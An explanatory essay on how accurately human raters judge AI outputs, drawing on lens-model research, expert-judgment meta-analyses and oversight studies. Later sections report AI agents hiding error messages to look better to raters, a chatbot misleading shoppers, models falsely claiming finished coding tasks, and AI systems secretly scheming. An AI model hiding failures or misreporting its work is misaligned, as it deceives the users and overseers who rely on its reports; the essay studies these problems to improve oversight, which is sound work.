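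Blaming experts' failures on unpredictable events can also be circular. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein take the experts' consistent failure as evidence that such events are unpredictable. They may be right, but that unpredictability can't then independently explain why the experts failed. Researchers using the lens model avoid this problem by measuring predictability separately. They calculate $R_e$ from the cues and the criterion, without using anyone's judgments.

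### Results from 259 judgment tasks

Karelaia and Hogarth gathered about 200 published and unpublished works and kept the 78 that reported full or nearly full lens-model statistics. These works dated from 1954 to 2006 and covered 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgments. On average, each environment had 19 people making 88 judgments each. The figures below come from this earlier working paper. The version published in 2008 covers 249 environments from 86 papers and reaches the same main conclusions.

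The analysis included only studies with a criterion other than the judgments of other participants. The results therefore don't cover tasks in which a developer knows only what other raters chose. They also come mostly from laboratories, with 208 laboratory environments and 48 field environments.

| Tasks | Number | $r_a$ | $G$ | $R_e$ | $R_s$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 259 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
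| With learning trials | 186 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Without learning trials | 67 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Novices | 200 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Some training | 29 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Experts | 27 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

With the earlier assumptions for converting correlations into percentages, the overall achievement of 0.55 would mean that judges choose correctly in about 69% of pairs. Rating AI outputs is probably more like the tasks without learning trials, for which the same conversion gives about 65%.

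If regular environments make people skilled, matching ($G$) should be higher where predictability ($R_e$) is higher. Across all the tasks, however, $R_e$ was almost uncorrelated with $G$ (−0.01) and with $R_s$ (0.08). This is weak evidence against Kahneman and Klein because their claim concerns years of practice, while a typical laboratory study gave people two or three artificial cues and about a hundred trials.

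The field studies are a fairer test. In them, predictability correlated at 0.52 with consistency, so people in more predictable settings applied their rules more steadily. Predictability correlated at 0.22 with matching, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 45 tasks. But a rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.08 to 0.48, so the relationship could still be substantial.

Even the 0.52 may partly reflect how researchers calculate $R_e$ and $R_s$. All the field studies had more than three cues, and using many cues with few cases inflates $R_e$, as in Grebstein's inkblot data. It also inflates $R_s$, so such studies will tend to report high values of both. Karelaia and Hogarth did not adjust for this, so the field result supports the theories, but less firmly than it appears to.

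### What experts do better

Experts' achievement was no higher than novices'. The two groups' raw averages for consistency, 0.83 and 0.79, were also too close to tell apart. Experts were more consistent only after Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for predictability and residual agreement, and the adjustment revealed no difference in achievement or matching.

The high $C$ for experts may represent knowledge that the researchers did not code. With the experts' averages, the lens model equation gives about 0.42 for the linear part and 0.06 for the residual part. For novices, the residual part is about 0.01. Some of what experts know therefore seems to lie outside the coded cues, or in combinations of them, but it adds little to their accuracy.

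Experts and novices mostly judged different things in these comparisons, and the experts' tasks were less predictable on average, so the results do not show that expertise is useless. Where clinicians judged the same patients, as in Grebstein's data, the more sophisticated ones had higher $G$. Together, these findings suggest that professional status alone is a weak guide to how accurate someone will be on an unfamiliar task.

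More cues also made matching harder. Matching averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more, while consistency hardly changed. A rater comparing two long answers has far more than three features to consider.

People had particular difficulty when one cue deserved most of the weight. Karelaia and Hogarth compared tasks with equally important cues to tasks in which each cue outweighed all the less important ones combined. Average achievement was 0.66 in the equal-weight tasks and 0.51 in the others, where matching and consistency were also lower. They suggest that people begin with simplified expectations that suit equal weights. In the spreadsheet example, a failed test should outweigh tone, length and formatting put together, so a rater who weights every feature equally will get such comparisons wrong.

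Raters who read a full answer find and assess the cues themselves, which may give them an advantage over the participants in many of these studies. In tasks with more than three cues, people who did this were less consistent than people who were given the cue values, but their judgments matched the criterion better, with an achievement of 0.62 against 0.46. The two kinds of task may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that finding cues helps. Still, it suggests caution about replacing a full answer with a short table of its features, which might make ratings more consistent but less accurate.

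### Corrected estimates and the case of the weather forecasters

Kaufmann and colleagues corrected lens-model results for measurement error in 49 tasks from 31 studies, all without feedback or opportunities to learn during the task. The basic correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two measurements' reliabilities. For example, where medical studies reported no reliability, they used an average repeat reliability of 0.73 for the physicians' judgments. That step alone would raise a correlation of 0.40 to 0.47. All the corrections together raised average achievement in medicine from 0.40 to 0.53.

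After correction, achievement across all domains rose from 0.39 to 0.45, matching from 0.63 to 0.77, and consistency from 0.77 to 0.85. Correcting for errors in the criterion is reasonable, because a rater shouldn't lose credit when the answer key is wrong. But the correction also removes some of the judge's own unreliability, which remains in the ratings a developer has to train on. The corrected figures therefore overstate the quality to expect from a single rater's labels.

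Expertise again made little difference to achievement, which was 0.37 for experts and 0.40 for students before correction, and 0.47 and 0.46 after. Experts were more consistent (0.83 against 0.71 before correction), but their matching was lower.

The individual studies support Shanteau's emphasis on tasks over professions. The judges in these studies were all business professionals with relevant experience, but their accuracy varied widely by task. Thirteen people from a magazine business, including executives and sales staff, predicted *Time*'s advertising sales with a correlation of 0.75. Forty-three bank loan officers reached 0.51 when judging which corporations had gone bankrupt. Thirty-eight professional security analysts reached 0.12 when predicting the returns of securities, about what one would expect from Kahneman and Klein's argument about share prices.

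Predictions of violence were among the least accurate. Thirty psychologists and psychiatrists tried to predict which of 40 male patients would become violent in their first week in hospital, and their accuracy was 0.12. In a similar study, 14 students reached 0.24. For psychology experts as a group, Kaufmann and colleagues report an average $R_e$ of 0.80 but a $G$ of only 0.17. They conclude that psychologists need to know more about how to combine the information.

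Another possible explanation, which is easy to check with the lens model, is that the psychologists had little useful evidence. The study of 40 patients used 19 cues, enough to produce an $R_e$ of about 0.7 by chance. The regression weights would then be largely noise, and even a perfect psychologist would appear to have poor matching. Unless the original researchers adjusted for this, we cannot tell from the figures whether the psychologists used the evidence badly or had hardly any to use. Training might help in the first case but would be wasted in the second.

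Weather forecasting is the clearest success. Kaufmann and colleagues list the results of Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in which two experts and two students forecast temperature and precipitation over roughly 150 to 180 days. Their forecasts correlated with outcomes at 0.96 for temperature, 0.74 for precipitation over 12 hours and 0.71 for precipitation over 24 hours. In a separate study, seven meteorologists judged the probability of hail from radar scans, and the correlation was 0.43. A temperature forecaster has strong cues and gets an undisputed measurement of the outcome within a day.

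If 0.96 is the average over all four forecasters, the two students must have averaged at least 0.92. Much of the success therefore came from the predictability of temperature and from what a student can learn in a few years, rather than from long experience. This was the only study in Kaufmann and colleagues' collection that compared experts and students directly on the same tasks, but four people are too few to establish how much expertise adds.

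### What people learn from different kinds of feedback

Karelaia and Hogarth distinguish three main kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback gives the judge the right answer after each judgment. Cognitive feedback describes the judge's own rule, such as how much weight the judge gives to length. Task information describes the true relationships, such as how much weight length deserves.

The measure of learning was the product $G R_s$, the part of accuracy that depends on the judge and not on the limits of the task. It averaged 0.51 in the first block of trials and had risen by an average of 0.20 by the last. The average gain was 0.35 with task information, 0.25 with cognitive feedback and 0.17 with outcome feedback. People who received no feedback gained 0.28, but that figure comes from only ten environments.

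The groups started at different levels, and people who start low have more room to improve. After adjusting for this and for features of the task, Karelaia and Hogarth found that task information still added about 0.1 to the gain, but they found no benefit from outcome or cognitive feedback. None of the three had a detectable effect on gains in achievement itself, so the case for task information is good but not overwhelming.

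Telling people the right answer does not help, because when cues are imperfect, even a good rule often gives the wrong answer. In the back-pain comparisons of Task C, a rater who always applied the best possible rule correctly would still be wrong on 40% of pairs. A person who changed the rule after each error would often abandon a good one. Earlier experiments that Karelaia and Hogarth cite fit this explanation. Outcome feedback helped in simple tasks with two cues but not in complex, uncertain ones, and in one experiment it made learning worse.

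This appears to contradict Kahneman and Klein, who treat rapid and "unequivocal" feedback as necessary for skill. The two positions are compatible if what matters most is that the feedback is unequivocal. A positive blood test is good evidence that a nurse was right to suspect an infection, but a patient's back pain after three months is very weak evidence of whether the advice was good. The amount of practice also matters, and the outcome-feedback studies averaged 115 learning trials, which is a few days' work for a busy rater and far less practice than a career provides.

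Task information can also come from other people's experience. Researchers identified the cues the neonatal nurses used and built a training programme to teach those cues to new nurses. Kahneman and Klein report that the programme spread widely in the nursing community, but they give no figures for its effect on accuracy. The method works only if somebody already knows which cues are valid.

### Feedback in a rater's working day

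A rater who chooses between two spreadsheet fixes submits the choice and sees another pair. If the chosen formula fails for a user a month later, the rater is unlikely to find out. Kaufmann and colleagues excluded studies with feedback because people get so little of it at work, and Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) did the same in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* for the same reason. Physicians, for example, lose track of patients who don't return or who go to another doctor. Many raters probably get even less feedback, since physicians at least see some of their patients again.

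The feedback a rater can get depends on the criterion. For a checkable fact, a developer can run the test and tell the rater the result at once, which comes close to Kahneman and Klein's conditions. A program can often score these tasks without a rater. For a written policy, staff who know the policy can return an answer in hours or days. When the criterion is a later outcome, such as harm to a user, feedback may never come. When it is the rater's own settled preference, nobody else can supply the answer, although judging the same item again on another day might reveal a careless choice.

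A company can use gold labels to give feedback on any of these tasks, and raters learn from them to reproduce the judgments of the staff who wrote them. Under Coyne's extension role, in which raters stand in for the designers, that is the aim, and the learning environment is kind. If the ratings are meant as evidence about a fact, gold labels help only to the extent that the staff are right. If the staff overrate polish, the raters will learn to overrate it too.

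Feedback about agreement with colleagues can be worse than no feedback. The raters in Task B, who judge code mostly by its explanation and neglect the test report, agree with one another on 80% of pairs and are right on 55%. Suppose one rater starts to use the test report exactly as the best rule would and stays as consistent as before. That rater is right on 80% of pairs but, if the residuals remain unrelated, agrees with each colleague on only 55%. This improvement would look like a sudden collapse in quality on a dashboard that displayed agreement, and a rater who wanted to keep the job would go back to judging by the length of the explanation.

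Like the typhoid ward, this is a wicked environment in Hogarth's sense. If the developer decides the "correct" answer by a majority vote that includes the rater's own, the rater also helps create the result that confirms their judgment, as happened in the ward.

The meta-analysis suggests a different use of the same time. Instead of giving raters a score for each pair, a developer could tell them that the test report predicts working code and that the length of the explanation barely does. This task information addresses the part of accuracy that is low in Task B. To learn the true weights, the developer first needs a set of pairs with a trustworthy criterion. In Task C, even correct weights would help little, because the text contains few clues to the outcome.

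A developer who hires professionals as raters still needs to ask what their feedback was about. A pharmacist who rates a chatbot's advice on medicines has probably learned to spot dangerous doses from years of checking prescriptions. That work gives much less practice at predicting whether an anxious stranger will misread a paragraph of warnings. Kahneman and Klein warn that people become overconfident when they apply knowledge that serves them well in one task to another. If the developer asks only which answer is better overall, the pharmacist's choice combines a practised judgment of the dose with an untested guess about the reader.

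## Whether the evidence in front of the rater settles the question

A pharmacist rating a chatbot's advice can read the dose on the screen but can't see what an anxious reader will do next. More skill would help the pharmacist judge the dose but would hardly help predict the reader's behavior. In the lens model, this limit is a property of the task and is measured by environmental predictability, $R_e$.

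A short calculation gives the limit for any task. Put all the items that look the same to the rater into one group. The rater has no basis for scoring two items in a group differently, so the best possible score for each is the group's average. If $Y$ is the criterion and $o$ is everything the rater sees, the highest correlation any rule can reach is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid o])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}}$$

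Suppose an AI agent attempts 100 software installations. Forty logs end in an error message, and all 40 of those installations failed. The other 60 logs end normally, but 15 of those installations failed too. If a rater sees only the endings, the highest possible correlation between the rater's judgments and the outcomes is 0.74, and the best yes-or-no rule is right 85% of the time. $R_e$, the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear prediction from the researcher's cues, can fall below this limit if the researcher leaves out a cue or the best rule isn't linear. It can exceed the limit only through sampling error.

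Whether a rater could have caught the 15 failures depends on how accessible the evidence was. Evidence is readable when it is on the screen and easy to take in, like an error message. It is hard to get when it requires long reading, testing or specialist knowledge, as with a long proof or a change to thousands of lines of code. It is missing when the rater has no access to it, because the agent acted out of sight or the effects will take months to appear. If the 15 failures appear on page 90 of the logs, a rater with a free afternoon has a limit of 1, but a rater with five minutes still has a limit of 0.74.

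Lens-model researchers draw a related distinction between cues that the experimenter gives to judges and cues that judges must work out for themselves. In tasks with more than three cues, judges who worked out the cues were more accurate, and Karelaia and Hogarth found that they also had higher matching (0.80 against 0.67). This seems to favour letting raters work out cues for themselves, although the analysis does not record how long that took. A rater with ten minutes cannot use a cue that takes two hours to find.

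*Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill* lists the fidelity of the information system as a separate component of skill. In rating work, that system would include a tool that cuts off long logs. More time helps a rater who has skimmed a complete log, but it cannot restore lines the tool has removed.

### Reading time and specialist knowledge

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of how much reading time affects accuracy. It collected 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of up to 6,000 words. For each question, five people had 40 seconds to look at the text and then five seconds to choose an answer. On half the questions, most of them chose wrongly. Other people read the same texts without a time limit, and the majority answer of three such readers was right on 93.5% of a sample of questions and on 89.1% of the harder half. However,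 the question writers earned bonuses for questions that skimmers got wrong, so hurried readers would probably do better on ordinary questions.

In later experiments, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave judges hard QuALITY questions with two possible answers but withheld the story. In 91% of debates, judges began by giving each answer a 45–55% chance. With a single human adviser who had read the story and argued for the wrong answer half the time, they answered 74% of questions correctly. In about half of their errors, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

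In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave people AI advisers on similar questions. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Accuracy rose to 78% with one adviser and to 88% with two advisers debating each other.

Specialist knowledge can matter as much as access to a text. GPQA, a 2024 test by Rein and colleagues, contains 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who held or were studying for a PhD in the field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting some items in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, despite having unrestricted web access and spending more than 30 minutes on average.

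The tests had different numbers of options, so the last column below shows each group's score rescaled so that guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100%.

| Who judged | What they had | Options | Correct | Distance from guessing to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues' judges | Question and answers only | 2 | 60% | 20% |
| Khan and colleagues' judges | One AI adviser with quotations | 2 | 78% | 56% |
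| Pang and colleagues' readers, harder half | Whole text, no time limit | 4 | 89% | 85% |
| GPQA non-specialists | The web | 4 | 34% | 12% |
| GPQA specialists | Training in the field | 4 | 65% | 53% |

The AI models in these experiments are long out of date, but the human scores still show how much a person's ability to answer the same question can depend on what they can read or understand. Non-specialists with half an hour and a search engine got about an eighth of the way to a perfect score. The question writers tried to make searching useless, so this result is closer to a worst case than to an average one.

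### People checking code

Evidence can be hard to use even when it is short. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers whether assertions written by language models were correct. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a function's result breaks a stated rule. The programmers saw each assertion with a small function and a description of the function's purpose. This was all they needed to judge the assertion, so the limit was 1.

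One of the paper's examples is a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The assertion looks reasonable, but it skips all pairs with equal values when it should only avoid comparing an entry with itself, so it rejects the right answer for a list containing 5 twice.

The programmers accurately judged 74% of correct assertions and 49% of incorrect ones, with confidence of about 4 out of 5 for both. Their average accuracy, about 62%, is close to the 58% in the invented Task C, where raters judge back-pain advice from text that contains only weak clues to the outcome. A developer who knew only the 62% and 58% could not tell that the back-pain raters need better evidence, while the programmers need help reading the evidence they have.

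Plain-language explanations of the assertions did not help overall. Programmers who read poor explanations gave fewer right answers than those who read accurate ones, yet they were more confident than those who had no explanation. In follow-up sessions, developers often checked the parts of an assertion against the documentation one at a time, which may be why they missed errors in assertions whose parts each looked plausible. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions, and newer models may make different mistakes.

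A judge who misses an error may have ignored the evidence or been unable to read it. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, found this ambiguity in a test of AI judges. The test edits an image so that a false statement about it becomes true, then checks whether the judge's verdict changes. One judge caught every false statement about the original images, but its verdicts never followed the edits on a set of 22 items. Before asking human raters for a verdict, a developer could ask them about the cue, for example whether the statement compares values or positions.

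Raters can still miss flaws when the material is simplified. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave ten marketing and sales professionals plain descriptions of eight AI data analyses, with the code hidden. Participants saw a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers earned a bonus. They caught none of the flaws consistently. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between \$800 and \$1,200 but tried only \$1,000, and five of the ten noticed. When a new group saw the description as separate steps, eight of nine noticed. With alternatives added to each step, four of nine noticed, but these groups are too small to show that the alternatives did harm.

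Participants overlooked omissions more often than explicit mistakes. Most did not notice that an analysis of sales peaks ignored seasonality, a basic consideration in their profession. No line in the description was wrong, so they had to think of the missing factor themselves.

At work, people also decide how closely to look. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracks pull requests, which are proposed changes awaiting approval, in open-source AI research projects. About 80% of those without detectable AI use received a formal review from another person, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with AI use. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest. Less attention could explain the decline, but so could cleaner code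 or larger changes that need fewer comments per line.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, report a bleaker result from another collection of GitHub projects. Most AI-generated pull requests received no review, and AI agents did much of the reviewing that took place. The two results come from different sets of projects, so neither gives a general rate of human checking. Both suggest that the existence of a review process is a poor guide to how much of the evidence a person has read.

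Scientists' own accounts are consistent with this. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% of accounts mention running the generated code, 3% mention automated tests and 2% mention review by another person. Respondents may have left out some checks. Still, running a program mainly shows whether it crashes, so it can miss errors such as a wrong formula.

Checking the available evidence takes effort for peer reviewers too. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One AI review reported a coding error that, if real, would invalidate a paper's core data, and the expert remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code to find it. Another expert thought an AI reviewer was right about some code but admitted not having read all of it. These individual remarks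 don't establish how often this happens, but they describe public evidence that reviewers would normally have missed.

### When part of what happened is out of sight

More reading time cannot help if the material lacks the decisive fact. Liang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *RLHS* (2025) with 200 people who shopped in a simulated online store. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asked a chatbot about the products. Only the chatbot had the full product table. Shoppers rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

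One version of the chatbot was trained on simulated ratings given before the outcome was known. Its average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65 once shoppers had the facts, and 64% regretted their purchase. The researchers also scored each decision directly, with −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at a good price. Shoppers' immediate ratings had no detectable correlation with that score.

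Another version was trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Its average barely changed (3.69 before, 3.71 after), and its immediate ratings did correlate with the score. Shoppers saw the same screen and answered the same question in both conditions. In lens-model terms, a statement such as "this set has 8K resolution" was a useful cue from one chatbot and a poor one from the other. $R_e$ therefore depends on the system producing the outputs as well as the kind of task, so a developer who measures it on one model cannot assume it will be the same for another.

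Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved a general result about raters who see only part of what happened. Let $s$ be the full course of events and $G(s)$ its true value. The rater sees only an observation $o(s)$ and forms beliefs $B(s' \mid o)$ about which events $s'$ could lie behind it. The proof assumes that the rater compares expected values under those beliefs and chooses according to the logistic formula used in reward modelling. The reward model then learns how good events appear to be:

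$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')$$

Their main example is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. The following values are invented. A successful installation is worth 5, not trying is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user doesn't know to fix it. If installation succeeds half the time, an agent that shows errors is worth 0.5 on average, and an agent that hides them is worth −0.5.

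When the agent hides a failure, the log doesn't mention the package. Suppose the rater sees such a log and thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried. The log then appears to be worth −1.2, and hiding errors appears to be worth 1.9 on average, compared with 0.5 for showing them. Training on these ratings favours hiding errors. Showing them appears better only if the rater thinks the agent hid a failure in more than two-thirds of such logs.

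The theorem compares the policy (a way of acting) that looks best to the rater with the policy that really is best, in cases where neither is best by the other standard. Let $J$ be a policy's true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its apparent one. The gap between them is the average overestimate minus the average underestimate:

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^{+} - \bar E^{-}$$

The best-looking policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so its gap, $J_{\text{obs}} - J$, must be larger. That means it must cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the extra overestimation deceptive inflation. An agent does this when it hides its errors, for example. They call reducing underestimation in a way that lowers $J$ overjustification. For example, an agent might fill the log with details the user doesn't want because a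 sceptical rater would otherwise assume that it had done nothing.

The result does not show that the best-looking policy always differs from the best one, and its proof requires that the same events always produce the same observation. The mismatch disappears if the rater knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly about the consequences. Lang and colleagues consider their model of the rater optimistic, because real people make further mistakes.

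A developer who knew what raters could see might try to correct their ratings for the missing information. Lang and colleagues show that this works in some cases but not in others, even with unlimited ratings and exact knowledge of the raters' beliefs. In the installation example, a success looks the same to raters whether or not the agent switched off error messages. Their ratings therefore determine only the average value of the two kinds of success, so they fit a reward that treats hiding errors as very good just as well as one that treats it as bad. In the example with the overlong log, however, the ratings contain enough information to recover the true values.

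A method that accounted for the rater's limited view found the best policy in three of four small simulations, while the standard method found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck.

Agents' own reports often give raters such a partial view. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites an OpenAI figure that 29% of GPT-5.5 samples on impossible coding tasks contained a false claim to have finished. A rater who reads only the final message cannot tell those claims from true ones. Giving the rater the full transcript and a way to run the tests supplies the missing evidence, though the rater may need more time or better tools to use it.

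### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, sort research tasks by how people can check them. A crisp task, such as a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a picture shows a bus, though few people could write down the criteria. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the label "hard-to-supervise" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

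This classification describes the criterion and the people judging, and it is independent of whether they have access to the evidence. A 300-page proof is crisp but takes a lot of work to check, while a short poem is fuzzy even though all of it is on the page. "Systematically flawed" also covers two different problems in the lens model. Raters may share a bad rule for using good evidence (low matching, $G$), or they may share a mistaken guess about something they cannot see (low $R_e$).

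Bowkis and colleagues focus mainly on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They consider a plan in which AI agents do most of this research and help estimate the probability that the next, more capable system is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. Researchers cannot safely release a powerful system to see whether it causes serious harm, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply for the real system.

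Raters must also combine results that may share the same mistake. Suppose each of ten papers, taken alone, doubles the odds that a system is safe. If the papers are independent, they multiply the odds by 1,024, but if they all rest entirely on one doubtful assumption, they multiply the odds by only 2. A rater could find no error in any of the papers and still badly misjudge the combined odds.

Science usually survives poor individual judgments because later results correct them. Physicists accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research lacks a similarly safe way to correct errors. If an assessment is too optimistic, developers may release a dangerous system, and the error could first come to light when the system causes a catastrophe.

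The argument is strongest for that final decision. Much of the work leading up to it allows correction. Bowkis and colleagues note that developers can test methods on weaker models, whose misbehaviour is often easy to spot. They also suggest practising on finished research projects whose results the AI has not seen. How much such practice reveals about a stronger system is another judgment that nobody can yet check.

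### Is judging easier than producing?

Many plans for supervising capable AI assume that recognising or criticising a right answer is easier than producing one, an assumption that Khan and colleagues state openly. If so, raters don't need to be as capable as the systems they judge. The idea has plenty of support. Multiplying two numbers to check a factorisation is far easier than finding the factors, and people who cannot draw can still tell which of two portraits looks like the sitter.

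The assumption mostly holds when raters can read the evidence. For example, a rater can reject a program they could not have written if a test report lists a failure.

The record is mixed when evidence takes a lot of work to check. A proof-checking program can verify every step of a proof written in its language, which removes most of the reading. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement means what it should, which resembles the task on which the programmers tested by Kaufman and colleagues caught only about half of the errors. Having four answers to choose from did little to help the non-specialists who took GPQA, although choosing looks easier than answering an open question. When the flaw is an omission, checking work can be no easier than doing it. To notice that an analysis ignores seasonality, a rater has to do part of the analyst's job and ask what a good analysis would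 contain.

Even when checking work is easier than doing it, checking may still take too long. Suppose a programmer would need a 40-hour week to write a change and an hour to check it, and an agent can write it in a minute. Checking is then 40 times faster than writing by hand, but one reviewer still cannot keep up with one agent, which can write 60 changes in the hour it takes to check one.

The assumption offers no reassurance when evidence is missing, because the system producing the output has information that the judge lacks. Liang and colleagues' chatbot had the product table, and Lang and colleagues' agent had information about whether it had hidden an error. Being skilled at recognising good answers does not give the judge this information. The developer has to supply it, for example by recording the agent's commands where the agent cannot alter them or by delaying the rating until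 the outcome is known.

Assessing whether a new AI system is safe poses a further difficulty, because the output to be rated is itself a judgment. To check an estimated probability of scheming, a rater has to repeat most of the work of producing it, which is deciding which experiments are relevant and how much they depend on one another.

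## Whether the same rater gives the same answer twice

Inconsistent judgment limits a rater's accuracy even when all the evidence is on the screen. If a question has one right answer, a rater who prefers answer A on Monday and answer B on Thursday was wrong at least once.

### A ceiling on accuracy

Repeat reliability differs from rater consistency, $R_s$, which measures how well a linear rule over the coded cues fits a single set of judgments. A rater who steadily follows a cue that nobody coded can have perfect repeat reliability and an $R_s$ close to zero.

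Choices that fit a consistent ranking can easily be mistaken for repeatable ones. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), five people compared short texts that argue against a claim. Between 83% and 89% of each person's choices fitted the ranking implied by those same choices, which the researchers took as a sign of stable preferences. But nobody judged the same pair twice. Each person made 170 comparisons among 130 texts for each claim, so a typical text appeared in fewer than three comparisons. A ranking built from so few choices will fit most of them even if some are random. The fit was clearly better than a chance baseline in 34 of 45 cases.

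The limit that repeat reliability places on $R_s$ applies to achievement as well, and one short derivation covers both. Suppose a rater could judge an item many times with no memory of having seen it. Let $T$ be the average of those judgments and $E$ the distance between today's judgment and that average, so that $Y_s = T + E$. If $E$ is random, it is unrelated to $T$, to the criterion and to the error on any other day. Two rounds of ratings then have only $T$ in common, and the correlation between them is

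$$r_{tt} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y_s)}$$

Now take any quantity $Z$ that stays the same from one day to the next. It can correlate with the judgment only through $T$, which gives

$$\mathrm{corr}(Z, Y_s) = \mathrm{corr}(Z, T)\,\sqrt{r_{tt}} \;\le\; \sqrt{r_{tt}}$$

The left-hand side is achievement when $Z$ is the criterion, and $R_s$ when $Z$ is the prediction of the rater's own linear rule. Neither can exceed the square root of repeat reliability, so a repeat correlation of 0.36 caps both at 0.6. Under the earlier conversion to paired choices, a rater with that repeat correlation makes the same choice again about 62% of the time and is right at most 70% of the time.

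The cap is accurate only if the errors are random. If raters remember their first answers, they repeat their errors and the cap comes out too high. If they learn the task between rounds, it can come out too low. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people scored 250 texts for subjectivity and later scored them again. The two sets of first scores were almost unrelated. The second sets correlated at 0.678, higher than either person's correlation with their own earlier scores. The texts included many on which the two had first disagreed, so some of that rise would have happened anyway. But they had probably also moved towards a shared standard, and a cap calculated from their correlations with their own earlier scores would be too low for the second round.

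### What happens when raters judge again

Few researchers check whether the same rater gives the same answer twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves. Most of those that gave the time between ratings had repeated the items within one session, when people may remember their answers.

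The researchers then had 16 crowd workers label four sets of 50 texts twice, two weeks apart. The workers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time and matched one another's 66.7% of the time. Earlier raters had disagreed on these texts, which is why they were chosen, so both figures would probably be higher for ordinary texts.

Safety labels show a similar level of self-agreement. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, asked people to mark 96 texts as hateful or not, then again two to eight weeks later. Half the texts were in a different language the second time, which did not make the labels less stable. The 22 people who passed every attention check gave the same label 74.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. Kappa equals the correlation between rounds when a rater flags the same share of texts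 each time. If raters did so here, a typical rater's correlation with any criterion is at most about 0.7, the square root of kappa.

Individual raters in that study repeated their own earlier answers between 20% and 91.6% of the time. Tossing a coin would give about 50%, so the rater at 20% was not just guessing. Someone who flagged nearly everything in the first round and very little in the second would produce such a figure, and could still pass attention checks that use clear-cut examples. That would be a change in the rater's threshold for flagging, not random error.

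Preferences between chatbot answers can be just as unsteady, even when people judge answers to their own questions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two replies to a question they had previously asked ChatGPT, one of which drew on stored facts about them. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 pairs again. They preferred the same reply in 51 of them (68%). This included 34 of the 46 pairs (74%) where they had first called one reply "much better" and 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better".

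With so few pairs, the 95% interval for the slight preferences runs from about 41% to 74%, which includes the 50% expected from a coin toss. The gap between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other reply. The natural criterion here is the participant's own settled preference, which no one else was better placed to know.

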